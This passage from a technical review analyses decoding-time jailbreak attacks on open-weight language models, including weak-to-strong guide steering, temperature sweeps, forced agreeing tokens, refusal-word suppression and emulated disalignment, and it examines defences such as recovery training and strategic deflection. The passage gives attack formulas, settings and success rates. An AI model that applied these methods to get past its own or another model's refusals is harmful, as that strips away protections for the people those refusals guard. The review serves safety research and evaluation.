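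The researchers print one pair of answers to explain GPT-4's scale, and the pair also shows how loosely the score tracks usefulness. Both answers concern tax fraud. The unsafe 7B model's answer, which scored 4, mentions fines and prison, advises understanding tax fraud "in order to avoid falling victim", and names false returns, hidden income and false deductions as methods. The 70B model's answer, which scored 5, adds failing to file a return, says a little more about each method, and warns that the tax authorities track offenders down. Most of what is printed from both answers would be familiar to a newspaper reader.

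### Whether the answers are correct

Harmful questions rarely come with an answer key, which makes it hard to tell a competent answer from a confident wrong one. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) avoids the problem by making a model refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then jailbreaking it. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original model's accuracy that is lost:

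$$\text{jailbreak tax} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on the questions the jailbroken model answers}}{\text{accuracy of the original model}}$$

A tax of zero means the jailbroken model is as accurate as it was before it learned to refuse. The tax can be negative if the model still refuses the hardest questions, because the questions it answers are then easier than average.

*Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (Lu, Guo and Kong, 2026) used this method to test weak-to-strong steering on a 70B Llama 3.1 model trained to refuse mathematics. An ordinary 8B model stood in for the unsafe guide, and an 8B model that refused mathematics stood in for the safe one. The test used 300 school word problems and 300 competition problems at each of three difficulty levels. The table gives the percentages for steering with α = 1.

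| | Word problems | Competition, level 1 | Competition, level 3 | Competition, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B guide alone: correct | 85 | 61 | 37 | 10 |
| Ordinary 70B model: correct | about 89 | 70 | 52 | 22 |
| Guides at every token: answered | 100 | 96 | 96 | 84 |
| Guides at every token: correct | 86 | 73 | 56 | 26 |
| Guides for 40 tokens only: answered | 98 | 89 | 80 | 66 |
| Guides for 40 tokens only: correct | 81 | 70 | 51 | 13 |

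(The 89 follows from the jailbreak taxes that Lu and colleagues report.)

On the competition problems, steering at every token recovered the large model's ability. At level 3, the steered model solved 56%, compared with 37% for the 8B guide and 52% for the ordinary 70B model. The word problems are a weaker test of this because the 8B model is nearly as good at them as the 70B one. With 300 problems in each group, differences of a few points could be chance.

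This is better evidence that the large model contributes something of its own than the harm scores are. However, it comes from a model that refuses a harmless subject, and steering may behave differently against full safety training. Stronger amplification also raised the jailbreak tax. With guides for 40 tokens, the tax at level 5 was zero at α = 1.5 and 32% at α = 2.

Stronger models may also lose less capability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tests 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models, using five biology benchmarks. The jailbreak tax shrank as the models became more capable, and Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost very little under nearly all the attacks. The study covers only one model family and uses harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. It applies only indirectly to weak-to-strong jailbreaking, because Claude's weights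 aren't public and outsiders can't use guide models to steer its choice of tokens.

### Whether the guides could stop early

Zhao and colleagues argue that the guides start the answer and the large model then relies on its own abilities. They infer this from the falling divergence curves and the low textual overlap. All three models run until the answer ends, and neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes a test in which the guides stop after the first few tokens.

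The maths results come closest to testing whether the large model continues alone once steering stops. Lu and colleagues describe the weak-to-strong method as steering only the first k tokens, a limit that isn't in Zhao and colleagues' formula, and set k to 40. Their table also includes steering throughout, with α = 1 in both cases, so the two differ only in when the guides stop. On word problems, stopping early made almost no difference. At level 3, the share of questions answered fell from 96% to 80%, and at level 5 from 84% to 66%. The large model usually carried on alone, but less reliably on long solutions. Some of the drop may come from the model going back to refusing, though the paper doesn't separate refusals from answers that ran out of space.

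Tests with openings supplied by hand also suggest that a few tokens may not be enough to jailbreak a model. When researchers gave the 70B model the unsafe model's first five tokens, the success rate on AdvBench was only 3.4%, although they put the tokens in the prompt, where they may have less effect than in the answer. Qi and colleagues found that even 40 harmful tokens often failed against Llama-2-7B-Chat. A guide model that runs for the whole answer can steer the target back toward harmful text whenever it starts to refuse, which a fixed opening can't do.

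The "one forward pass" that Zhao and colleagues count for each question covers generating a whole answer with three models. A 200-token answer takes 200 passes through the target and 200 through each of the two guides, 600 in all. The guides add little computation for a 70B target, but two 7B guides slightly more than double the computation for a 13B target. The count of zero backward passes also leaves out training the unsafe guide. An attacker trains it only once, and using a base model instead lowers the success rate to about a third.

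### Newer targets

In a summary for general readers, Zhao and colleagues claim that the attack makes "even the most advanced models" produce unsafe content over 99% of the time. But the models in their main tests date from 2023. In an appendix, they added one newer target, Llama 3 70B, and steered it with a jailbroken Llama 3 8B. On MaliciousInstruct, the success rate was over 95% and the harm score was 3.74. They don't report the jailbroken 8B model's own scores, so we can't tell from this test what the larger model added.

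Lu and colleagues independently tested the attack on later models, using 200 harmful requests from each of two benchmarks. The targets were Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI with stronger safety training. They identified harmful answers with HarmBench's trained classifier instead of refusal phrases. The classifier matched human judgments on 88.3% of answers in Mu's larger dataset. They also rated how harmful each answer was by StrongREJECT's rules.

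The weak-to-strong method succeeded less than 30% of the time against gpt-oss-120b. A version that used the original formula with α = 1 and steered every token also stayed below 30%, so stopping the guides early can't fully explain the low rate. OpenAI trained this model to reason about its safety rules before it answers, and a refusal that forms during that reasoning may be harder to steer than an opening phrase. Lu and colleagues attribute the low rate to the multiplication itself, which is unstable when the probabilities are tiny.

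Changing the rule for combining the three models then raised the success rate to that of the unsafe 20B guide alone. By this measure, an attacker would have gained nothing by adding the 120B model, so any advantage must come from the quality of its answers.

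## Attacks that need no specially trained unsafe model

The weak-to-strong attack is much less effective without a retrained guide model, but several other decoding attacks need no retraining. They vary the target model's sampling settings, overwrite some of its output tokens, or combine a public base model with its public aligned version.

### Changing only the sampling settings

*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang et al., 2023) describes the simplest of these attacks, which Zhao and colleagues used as a baseline. The attacker tries many sampling settings on one question and keeps an answer that isn't a refusal. This requires no second model and no change to the question, but a person or a scoring program has to pick out the answer that worked.

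The attack changes the odds of a refusal and samples many responses, and the two effects reinforce each other. Suppose a model chooses only between a refusing and an agreeing first word, and refusing is 999 times likelier at temperature 1. Dividing the raw scores by a temperature T raises those odds to the power 1/T, so at temperature 2 refusing is only about 32 times likelier. At temperature 1, the chance of getting the agreeing word at least once is 0.1% in one try and 2% in 20 tries. At temperature 2, it is 3% in one try and 46% in 20.

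Zhao and colleagues report success rates for this attack without a control that gets as many tries at the default settings, so it is unclear how much repeated trying contributes. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) provide something close to that control in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*. They put 128 harmful requests to eight open-weight models and kept sampling at each model's default settings until a judge model found a harmful answer or a fixed budget of tokens ran out. Repeated sampling alone succeeded on 91.4% of requests for Vicuna 7B, which is weakly aligned, 32.0% for Gemma 3 4B, 11.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and only 3.9% (five requests) for Llama 2 7B.

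In Zhao and colleagues' test, the best of 20 temperatures had a 94.0% success rate on the 13B Llama 2 model. The difference between 94.0% and 3.9% can't be credited to temperature, because the models, the questions and the tests of success all differ. The test of success probably matters most, because GPT-4 gave low harm ratings to the answers that passed the refusal-phrase test.

A safety system prompt seems to stop the attack, though the evidence is limited. Zhao and colleagues quote Huang and colleagues' report that it never succeeded with the prompt in place, but did not repeat the test. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of threat models also lists the system prompt among the things this attack modifies, so removing it is apparently part of the method, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this.

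A result of zero is plausible, because sampling can only draw tokens to which the model already gives some probability, and a system prompt that demands refusal can make the agreeing ones very rare. But zero successes in a small test would not show that harmful answers had become impossible. If each try had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, all 49 tries on each of 100 questions would fail about 61% of the time. The weak-to-strong attack still worked with the system prompt because the guides can multiply an agreeing token's odds by a large factor, however rare the token was.

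### Forcing and suppressing tokens

An attacker who controls decoding can also force the model to output particular tokens. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*, do this by adding a large number to a token's raw score, which gives it nearly all the probability after the softmax. They force a short agreeing phrase at the start of the response. After that, whenever the model is about to write a word from a short list of refusing or disapproving words, they force that word's opposite instead. The target model writes everything else, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the subject.

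They tested four models with six or seven billion parameters on the 520 AdvBench requests. The table gives the share of answers that a separate language model judged harmful. Two rows show attacks on the prompt, one that asks the model to begin by agreeing and one that adds a string of characters found by the automatic search of Zou and colleagues.

| Attack | Vicuna | ChatGLM2 | Marcoroni | Llama 2 fine-tune |
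|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for an agreeing opening | 87.3% | 54.2% | 64.0% | 23.7% |
| Searched string in the prompt | 76.9% | 21.0% | 49.6% | 40.6% |
| Forced opening only | 80.8% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 64.2% |
| Word replacement only | 68.1% | 50.4% | 71.2% | 30.4% |
| Forced opening and word replacement | 91.2% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 68.7% |

Most of the effect comes from the forced opening, which alone reached 64.2% on the Llama 2 fine-tune. Word replacement added about four points. The attack also clearly outperforms asking for the same opening in the prompt on every model except Vicuna, because a model can ignore a request but can't undo a forced token. However, the comparison doesn't include results for the models without an attack. Zhao and colleagues found that a larger Vicuna failed to refuse 85% of AdvBench requests without an attack, so it's hard to tell from the Vicuna results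 how much the method adds.

The prompt stays intact, so no added text can change the topic of the response. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a string found by search happened to contain words about programming tutorials, and Marcoroni responded with a harmless tutorial script.

Zhang and colleagues also scored answers by whether they contained refusal words. This test is nearly useless for their method, since word replacement removes many of those words. With word replacement alone, 92.3% of the Llama 2 fine-tune's answers contained no refusal words, but only 30.4% were judged harmful. Replacing words with their opposites can also make an answer false. In one printed example, ChatGLM2 states that insider trading is legal in many countries, after the attack changed "illegal" to "legal".

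Zhao and colleagues cite this work to show that simply forcing an agreeing word is not enough, giving a success rate of 33% on Llama 2. The figure matches one result in Zhang and colleagues' paper, 33.27%, which needs three qualifications before anyone compares it with weak-to-strong jailbreaking:

- It comes from a version of Llama 2 7B that a member of the public had fine-tuned, whose safety training may differ a lot from that of Meta's chat model.
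- It is the rate for a one-word opening. A phrase of a few words raised it to 68.7%.
- It is the share of answers judged harmful. The same one-word attack scored 79.4% by the word test, which is closer to the measure behind Zhao and colleagues' own 99%.

The more general point still holds after these corrections, because even the full method failed to get harmful answers to almost a third of requests on that model.

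In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked for the email addresses and phone numbers of 50 people named in a public text corpus. Between 88% and 100% of the answers contained something in the right format. Only some of the details were real, so these rates measure compliance more than leakage.

Suppressing refusals is a problem for any defence that relies on refusing. In *Strategic Deflection*, Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025) describe another technique from Huang and colleagues, which lowers the scores of refusal words at every step. They argue that training a model to return to refusing after a harmful opening may not help, because an attacker who edits every distribution can suppress the later refusal as well as the first. If they are right, this kind of attack doesn't depend on alignment being shallow.

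Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that the argument has limits. Although word replacement operates throughout the answer, on its own it got harmful answers to only 30.4% of requests on the Llama 2 fine-tune and 50.4% on ChatGLM2. A word list can't cover every way of declining, and a model prevented from writing "cannot" can still change the subject. The unsafe guide in a weak-to-strong attack changes the probability of every token, so it can also affect refusals that a word list would miss.

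### Reversing alignment with two public models

Emulated disalignment steers a base model away from its own aligned version. This again requires a second model, but developers have already released both.

Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on four pairs of 7B models: Llama 1 with Vicuna, Llama 2 with its chat version, Mistral with its instruction-tuned version, and Alpaca with Beaver. Alpaca, the base model in the last pair, had already been trained to follow instructions, but not for safety. They took 200 harmful and 200 harmless questions from each of three public datasets. Two automatic classifiers checked the answers. OpenAI's moderation tool received only the answer, while Llama Guard also received the question.

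Four families, three datasets, two types of question and two classifiers make 48 comparisons. Emulated disalignment had the highest rate of harmful answers in 43 of them. It competed with three methods that also need no training:

- the base model with a system prompt telling it to be malicious
- the aligned model with the same prompt
- the base model steered by the contrast between a malicious and a benign prompt

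The five comparisons it lost all involved harmful questions scored by the moderation tool.

According to the paper's abstract, the method "doubles the harmfulness of pretrained models". The comparison is with the base model given the same malicious system prompt that emulated disalignment uses. The table's first column gives the paper's overall averages, and the other two give averages calculated from its results for each type of question.

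| Family | All questions | Harmful questions | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 19.5% → 32.0% | 32% → 43% | 7% → 22% |
| Llama 2 | 21.3% → 37.0% | 32% → 46% | 11% → 28% |
| Mistral | 15.3% → 27.0% | 27% → 38% | 3% → 16% |
| Alpaca | 27.4% → 57.6% | 42% → 62% | 13% → 53% |

The overall rate doubles only for Alpaca and rises by 64% to 76% for the other three families. On harmful questions, the ones a jailbreak is meant to get answered, the rate rises by between a third and a half in every family. Much of the overall gain comes from harmless questions, where the rate at least doubles in every family and more than quadruples in two.

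Abusive answers to harmless questions are a different kind of harm from competent answers to dangerous ones. In Zhou and colleagues' examples, a question about why people eat turkey at Thanksgiving gets a tirade about Americans, and a question about abandoned buildings gets a passage about race and violent crime. They explain that the malicious prompt makes the base model write a few hostile tokens even after a harmless question, and the text so far then has the same effect as a harmful question. These rates therefore measure how readily the combination produces offensive text, and are weak evidence of whether it would give anyone useful help with a crime.

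A base model alone can produce some of the same effect. When given five examples of harmful exchanges, it matched emulated disalignment without examples, although adding examples to emulated disalignment raised its rate of harmful responses further.

As the amplification factor α rises, the rate of harmful answers goes up and then down in models from 7B to 70B. When α was too high, the Llama 2 combination produced rows of asterisks or broken links. The useful values of α were below 1 for the three families whose base model had never learned to follow instructions.

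### Whether safer models become more harmful when reversed

The formula suggests that a better-aligned model should give the attacker more to reverse. To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on Anthropic's public dataset of preferred and rejected answers, then trained seven aligned versions of it at alignment strengths from one-eighth to eight. The strength sets how much weight training gives to the preferences compared with staying close to the base model. They also trained seven deliberately harmful models on the reversed preferences at the same strengths. A reward model trained on the same dataset scored how safe the answers were.

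Over most of the range, safer aligned models had more harmful reversed versions. Even at α = 1, the reversed versions gave more harmful answers than the models trained directly for harm.

The theory behind emulated disalignment explains the first result. If training at strength $s$ on a preference reward $r$ reaches the ideal solution, the aligned model is proportional to $P_{\text{base}}\,e^{\,s\,r}$. Reversing it then gives

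$$P_{\text{base}}\left(\frac{P_{\text{base}}}{P_{\text{align}}}\right)^{\alpha} \;\propto\; P_{\text{base}}\,e^{-\alpha s\,r}$$

so the alignment strength and α matter only through their product. Reversing a model of strength 4 with α = 1 should give the same result as reversing a model of strength 1 with α = 4. In this idealised case, stronger alignment gives the attacker nothing that a higher α couldn't.

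By the same equation, the reversed models and the directly trained harmful ones should be equally harmful at α = 1. Zhou and colleagues found the reversed models more harmful, a result they call surprising and don't explain. Real training stops short of the ideal solution, so the directly trained models may have been less harmful than the theory predicts.

The claim that stronger alignment leads to greater potential for harm held for weak and moderate alignment in this test but failed for the safest models. At the highest alignment strengths, the reversed versions were much less harmful than the directly trained ones, and raising α widened the gap. An α of 0.25 worked better there, which fits the idea that the product of α and alignment strength had become too large for token-by-token decoding. The experiment also used a single preference dataset to train both the models and the scorer.

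Tests on models in public use give some support to this. Zhou and colleagues paired base models with aligned models from other families that share their vocabulary, using the same α throughout. The Llama 2 chat model was the most effective aligned partner for the Llama 1 and Llama 2 base models and came within a point of the best for Alpaca. Its developers had optimised it for safety more explicitly than the developers of the other aligned models tested.

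### Searching for harmful answers

The sampling attack finds a harmful answer only if one happens to come up. Lin and colleagues instead define the "jailbreak oracle problem", which is to determine whether a model, given a prompt and a decoding method, can produce an answer that a given judge labels harmful and whose probability is above a threshold.

Longer answers always have lower probabilities, so the threshold has to fall with length. Lin and colleagues set it at

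$$\tau(n) = \varepsilon \cdot L_n$$

where $L_n$ is the average probability of the first $n$ tokens in the model's typical answers, estimated from harmless prompts, and ε is usually 10⁻⁴. They describe this as covering harmful answers that might appear once in 10,000 generations. That reading is too simple, because the threshold applies to one exact wording. A typical 200-token answer is itself extremely improbable, so a harmful one could pass the threshold and still almost never appear word for word. On the other hand, thousands of differently worded harmful answers could together be fairly common.

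Checking every answer is impossible, even with only ten allowed tokens at each step. The search program BOA first samples ten answers in the ordinary way. If none is harmful, it searches the tree of possible answers. For each partial answer, it generates a few continuations, has a judge model score how close they come to fulfilling the request, and extends the most promising branch. Ordinary sampling would keep returning to refusals, so BOA chooses among the allowed tokens with equal probability for the first 20 positions and follows the model's own probabilities after that. Each prompt has a ten-minute limit.

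The table compares the search with plain repeated sampling that processed the same number of tokens. It gives the share of the 128 prompts for which each method found a harmful answer at the model's default settings.

| Model | Repeated sampling | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 14.1% | 16.4% |
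| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.9% | 7.0% |

The search always found more prompts, but repeated sampling found at least 48% as many in every case and over 80% as many on four of the eight models. On Llama 2, the search found nine prompts and repeated sampling found five.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the search found harmful answers for 12.5% of the 128 prompts with a threshold of ε = 1, 24.2% with 10⁻⁴ and 31.3% with 10⁻⁸. The strictest threshold, ε = 1, admits only wordings at least as likely as the average typical answer, so for 16 of the prompts a harmful answer was not especially unlikely.

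The choice of judge can change these figures a lot. During development, Lin and colleagues compared judges on Llama 2 7B. They found harmful answers for 35% of prompts with a simple word filter and 70% with a small Qwen model, which they chose because its rate was the highest. A high rate could mean that the judge guides the search well or that it counts too many answers as harmful, and the comparison doesn't show which. The main results give 7.0% for Llama 2 7B, so the comparison must have used different prompts or settings.

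A single greedy answer can also miss harmful answers that the search finds. Lin and colleagues took prompts that an automatic attack had optimised against Llama 3.1. Greedy decoding gave a harmful answer to 25.0% of them, and the search found one for 39.1%. For another attack on Qwen 3, the figures were 13.3% and 46.9%. Some of the difference is not due to the attacks, since the search had already found harmful answers to 24.2% of the plain requests on the Llama 3.1 family and 21.1% on the Qwen 3 family.

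### Prompts that look safe under only one setting

Huang and colleagues suggested that alignment training overfits to a model's default decoding settings, so the model refuses reliably only under those settings. Lin and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, whose default settings are top-p 0.9 and temperature 0.6. The search found harmful answers for 24.2% of prompts under the default settings and for more than 90% with top-k sampling, whether k was 5, 10 or 20.

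The gap arises because the two methods discard tokens differently. Where a refusing word has 97% of the probability, top-p at 0.9 allows nothing else, but top-k with k = 5 keeps four other tokens, one of which may begin an agreeing answer. The 90% therefore measures what the model can produce. An ordinary user who switched to top-k sampling would still see refusals most of the time, because the refusing word would keep its 97%.

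For 30 of the 128 prompts, the search found no harmful answer under the default settings but found one under the alternatives. Lin and colleagues take this as support for the overfitting hypothesis and say such prompts can look safe purely because of the setting used to test them.

The default result for these 30 prompts is uncertain because the search can end without a harmful answer either when it has covered everything above the threshold or when its ten minutes run out. On Llama 3.1 8B, it ran out of time on 89 of the 128 prompts (69.5%) and found harmful answers for another 31, leaving only eight that it searched completely. So for at least 22 of the 30 prompts, it is unknown whether a harmful answer exists under the default settings.

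This is unsurprising given the size of the search. The model had an average of 2.33 allowed tokens at each step, and the search reached a depth of about 23 tokens, which would make some 280 million different paths. Top-p at 0.8, one of the alternative settings, allows only a subset of the tokens that 0.9 allows at the same temperature. If the search found a jailbreak for a prompt at 0.8 but not at 0.9, with the temperature unchanged, the most likely reason is that the wider search ran out of time.

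The experiment does establish that a model can pass a test at its default settings and still give harmful answers when a few unlikely tokens are chosen. Some of those answers begin with a refusal. In one printed example, the model declines to write a thread denying climate change, then writes a sample of what one might look like.

Lin and colleagues ran the same search on a model that had undergone latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to stay safe while an adversary disturbs its internal activations. The search found no harmful answers under the default settings, and found them for three of the 128 prompts (2.34%) under top-k sampling with k = 5. With the same kind of sampling, it had found harmful answers for more than 90% of prompts on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, so a model's safety need not depend strongly on the decoding setting.

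They report no timeout rate with these two figures, so some of the apparent safety could again come from unfinished searches. The search is also limited to answers that the model's own top-p or top-k rule allows. An attacker who forces tokens or adds the log-probabilities of guide models can reach answers outside that set.

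## Defence experiments and what they show about the cause

If jailbreaks succeed because safety training has little effect beyond the first few tokens of an answer, training that also affects later tokens should stop them. It should help most against attacks that only need to get past those first tokens, and less against attacks that interfere with every token. Several groups have built defences that are relevant to these predictions, but most focused on attacks that change the prompt rather than the decoding.

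### Training a model to turn back

In the most direct test, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model saw only the instruction and learned to refuse, as in ordinary safety training. The other half, it also saw the first k tokens of the harmful answer, with k chosen at random between 1 and 100, and learned to refuse from that point on. These texts are incoherent because the refusal interrupts the harmful answer.

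To keep the model useful, the researchers also trained it on harmless instructions, with the original chat model's own answers as targets. The full objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\; 0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(r\mid q,h_{\le k})\big] + 0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(y'\mid q')\big]$$

where $q$ is a harmful instruction, $h_{\le k}$ is the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and $r$ is the refusal. The harmless instruction and its answer are $q'$ and $y'$. Meta hasn't published how it aligned the model, so the researchers could only add this training to the finished product.

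The table gives the attack success rates before and after.

| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Searched string in the prompt, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Searched string in the prompt, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
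| Changed sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The defence only slightly reduced the quality of the model's answers to general instructions. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares those answers with an older OpenAI model's, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The results for supplied openings fit the shallow-alignment explanation well. Extra refusal training can't account for them, because Lyu and colleagues found that a copy of the model trained only on ordinary refusals still failed more than 75% of the time when given a harmful opening.

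The results for changed sampling are harder to interpret. Half of the safety examples strengthen the ordinary refusal at the first token, so sampling is less likely to start a harmful answer. The other half teach the model to recover once a harmful answer has started. Either effect could have lowered the rate from 54.9% to 11.3%, and the table compares the new model only with the original. Testing a copy trained only on the first kind of example (k = 0 throughout) would help separate the two effects.

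The searched strings retained much more of their effectiveness. If such a string only made the model open by agreeing, the retrained model should then refuse as reliably as it does after a supplied opening. The 18% success rate suggests that the string, which stays in the prompt for the whole answer, also weakens the later refusal.

Recovery training also does not prevent further fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues report that a model trained this way loses less of its safety after fine-tuning on harmless data. They also found that fine-tuning on harmful examples still breaks its safety, though less completely in several cases.

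### Protecting only the first five tokens

The same paper also tests the explanation from the other direction. If safety depends on the first few tokens, holding those tokens in place during later fine-tuning should preserve it. The researchers changed the training loss so that the gradient for each token has a weight:

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\,\log\frac{P_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid q,y_{<t})}{P_\theta(y_t\mid q,y_{<t})}\right)$$

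Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. The weight falls as the fine-tuned model makes a token more likely than the aligned model does, and it falls faster when $\beta_t$ is larger. Qi and colleagues used a β of 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Once training has made a token 20 times more likely, its weight is 0.5% with β = 2 and 85% with β = 0.1, so training almost stops changing the second to fifth tokens but is barely constrained on later ones.

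After ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 88.9% of test instructions, compared with 4.6% when the constraint was applied. For Gemma, the rates were 81.6% and 1.9%. Fine-tuning Llama on a harmless dialogue-summarising task also raised its rate of harmful answers, from 1.5% to 23.4%, but only to 3.2% with the constraint. The constrained model's summaries scored almost as well (50.1 against 51.7). The largest loss in task performance was on arithmetic word problems, where Llama solved 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it.

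The harmful training could change the model's output almost freely from the sixth token onwards, and the model still refused. This is good evidence that refusal depends mostly on the first five tokens. It doesn't show that the rest of the answer stayed safe, because a model that refuses at the first token never reaches the part that the training changed. Giving the constrained model a harmful opening to continue would test that.

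The constraint does not defend against weak-to-strong jailbreaking, because it works only when a company runs the fine-tuning service and therefore chooses the loss. Someone who makes an unsafe guide from downloaded weights will use the ordinary loss.

### Gradient ascent on harmful answers

Zhao and colleagues tried to defend against their own attack by applying gradient ascent to harmful answers. Unlike ordinary training, this raises the loss on those answers, which makes them less likely. They took 100 steps on the 13B Llama 2 chat model, using 200 harmful questions with answers.

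They write in the introduction that this "reduces the attack success rate by 20%", directly after describing the weak-to-strong results. But that figure fits only the attacks that change the sampling settings, whose success rate fell by 20 to 40 points in the results section. The success rate of the weak-to-strong attack fell by only 5 to 10 points. It started at about 99% on this model, so the attack still succeeded roughly nine times in ten.

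The defence also had little effect on performance. Accuracy on word problems fell from 32.2% to 31.5% with one worked example in the prompt, and stayed at about 35% with three. The paper also reports a drop of 0.04 on a test of truthfulness, which would be four percentage points if the scale, which isn't given, runs from 0 to 1.

Gradient ascent may have done so little against guide models because its gradients are largest on tokens the model finds unlikely. It therefore pushes hardest on the first token of a harmful answer, which an aligned model already avoids, and would make the opening refusal firmer while changing little later. A firmer opening does help against changed sampling, but an attacker with a guide model can overcome it by using a larger amplification factor. A divergence curve for the defended model would show whether the defence mainly changed the opening. Gradient ascent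 also gives the model nothing to write instead of the harmful text, whereas recovery training supplies a refusal.

### Answering harmlessly instead of refusing

An attacker can suppress refusals at every token, so Rachidy and colleagues designed a defence, Strategic Deflection, that doesn't rely on refusals. It trains the model to give a harmless answer on the same subject. If asked for ideas for stealing from a museum, the model would agree to help and then describe how museums protect their collections.

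The training data came from the 100 requests in MaliciousInstruct. GPT-4o rewrote each request as a harmless question on the same topic, and a Mistral model answered both versions. Both answers in a pair began with the same agreeing phrase, and using 34 such phrases for each request gave 3,400 pairs. Because the openings are identical, the model being trained can learn the difference only from the text that follows.

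The training method, contrastive preference optimisation, minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log P_\theta(y^+\mid q)-\beta\log P_\theta(y^-\mid q)\big)\;-\;\lambda\log P_\theta(y^+\mid q)$$

where $y^+$ is the deflecting answer and $y^-$ the harmful one. The first term makes the deflecting answer likelier relative to the harmful one, and the second makes it likelier outright. The choice of method mattered a great deal. On Llama 3.2 3B, the attack described below succeeded 8.5% of the time after this training and 72.6% of the time after direct preference optimisation on the same data.

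The attack, which the researchers call LogitsTrap, forces the model to begin by agreeing and promising a step-by-step guide, then lowers the scores of refusal words at every token. They also rebuilt the recovery-trained Llama 2 model of Qi and colleagues from its published code and attacked it the same way. The table gives success rates on AdvBench, judged by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Model | No added defence | Recovery training | Strategic Deflection |
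|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92.6% | 59.4% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89.3% | not tested | 8.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | not tested | 13.1% |

The recovery-trained model almost always returned to refusing when Qi and colleagues supplied the opening of its answer and then let it decode normally. It failed to do so 59.4% of the time when the attacker also kept removing the words it would use to refuse. The two tests used different requests and judges, and the 59.4% varied by about eight points between runs, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain fully. Shallow alignment is therefore only part of the weakness. Another part is that a refusal depends on a few predictable words, however late it comes.

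The deflecting models still refused most plain harmful requests (98.0%, 85.6% and 92.1%, in the order of the table). Their scores on general tests mostly moved by a few points, but each test had only 100 questions, too few to detect a small loss. The attack also resembles the training, because every deflecting answer in the training data follows an agreeing opening, and LogitsTrap forces the same kind of opening.

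Zhao and colleagues measured success by checking answers for refusal phrases. A deflecting answer contains none, so this test would wrongly count it as a jailbreak. Anyone testing guide models against a deflection defence would need a judge that assesses the content of the answers.

### Deciding before answering

*ShallowDefend* instead makes use of shallow alignment. If a short span at the start of an answer determines the rest, a developer can use that span for an explicit safety decision. The model first writes an assessment of what the user wants, then a label such as COMPLY or REFUSE, and then the reply.

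Ma and colleagues trained this with reinforcement learning on an equal mix of harmless conversations and conversations that spread a harmful request over several messages. They rewarded only the last turn, where the harmful request arrives. In one version, a rule checks whether the label matches the known nature of the conversation, so no judge is needed. In the other, a classifier judges the reply, and the model may also redirect the user to something safe.

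For Llama 3.1 8B, the average share of safe replies on five test sets rose from 59.9% to 90.4% with the rule and 92.9% with the classifier. For Qwen3 8B, it rose from 46.1% to 93.4% with the rule and 87.6% with the classifier. The prompt that asks for this format gave only part of the gain by itself, reaching 66.3% for Llama and 71.8% for Qwen in the rule-based version. On a set of multi-turn jailbreaks not used in training, the Llama model gave safe replies only 58.5% of the time with the rule and 71.1% with the classifier.

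The main drawback was that the models refused more harmless requests. On one test of this, the Llama model's refusal rate rose from 30.0% to 54.4% with the rule, and the Qwen model's rose from 15.6% to 56.8%. Average scores on six general tests barely changed.

Forcing the label REFUSE gave a safe reply every time, even before the reinforcement learning, which supports the idea that an early commitment determines the rest of an answer. But the design offers little protection against an attacker who controls decoding, because they could force COMPLY just as easily or use guide models to raise its probability. The format also depends on a system prompt, which anyone running the weights can leave out.

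Reasoning models give a developer more text to work with. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, used a language model to score four things separately:

- whether the reasoning examines the safety of the request
- whether the reasoning and the answer are both free of harmful content
- whether the two agree
- whether the answer offers something useful

A single reward for the whole response can miss cases where a refusal follows harmful reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, was tested on both its answers and its reasoning. Before the training, 94.6% of its answers were safe, but its reasoning dealt adequately with the danger only 38.0% of the time. After the training, the figures were 98.8% and 73.0%.

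These scores show that the reasoning more often contains a proper safety analysis. They don't measure depth as a divergence curve does, by how far the model's next-token distributions moved at each position.

Safety training can make a model worse at reasoning. Sun and colleagues reduce the damage by removing the part of each safety update that would worsen performance on ordinary problems:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\;g_s\cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

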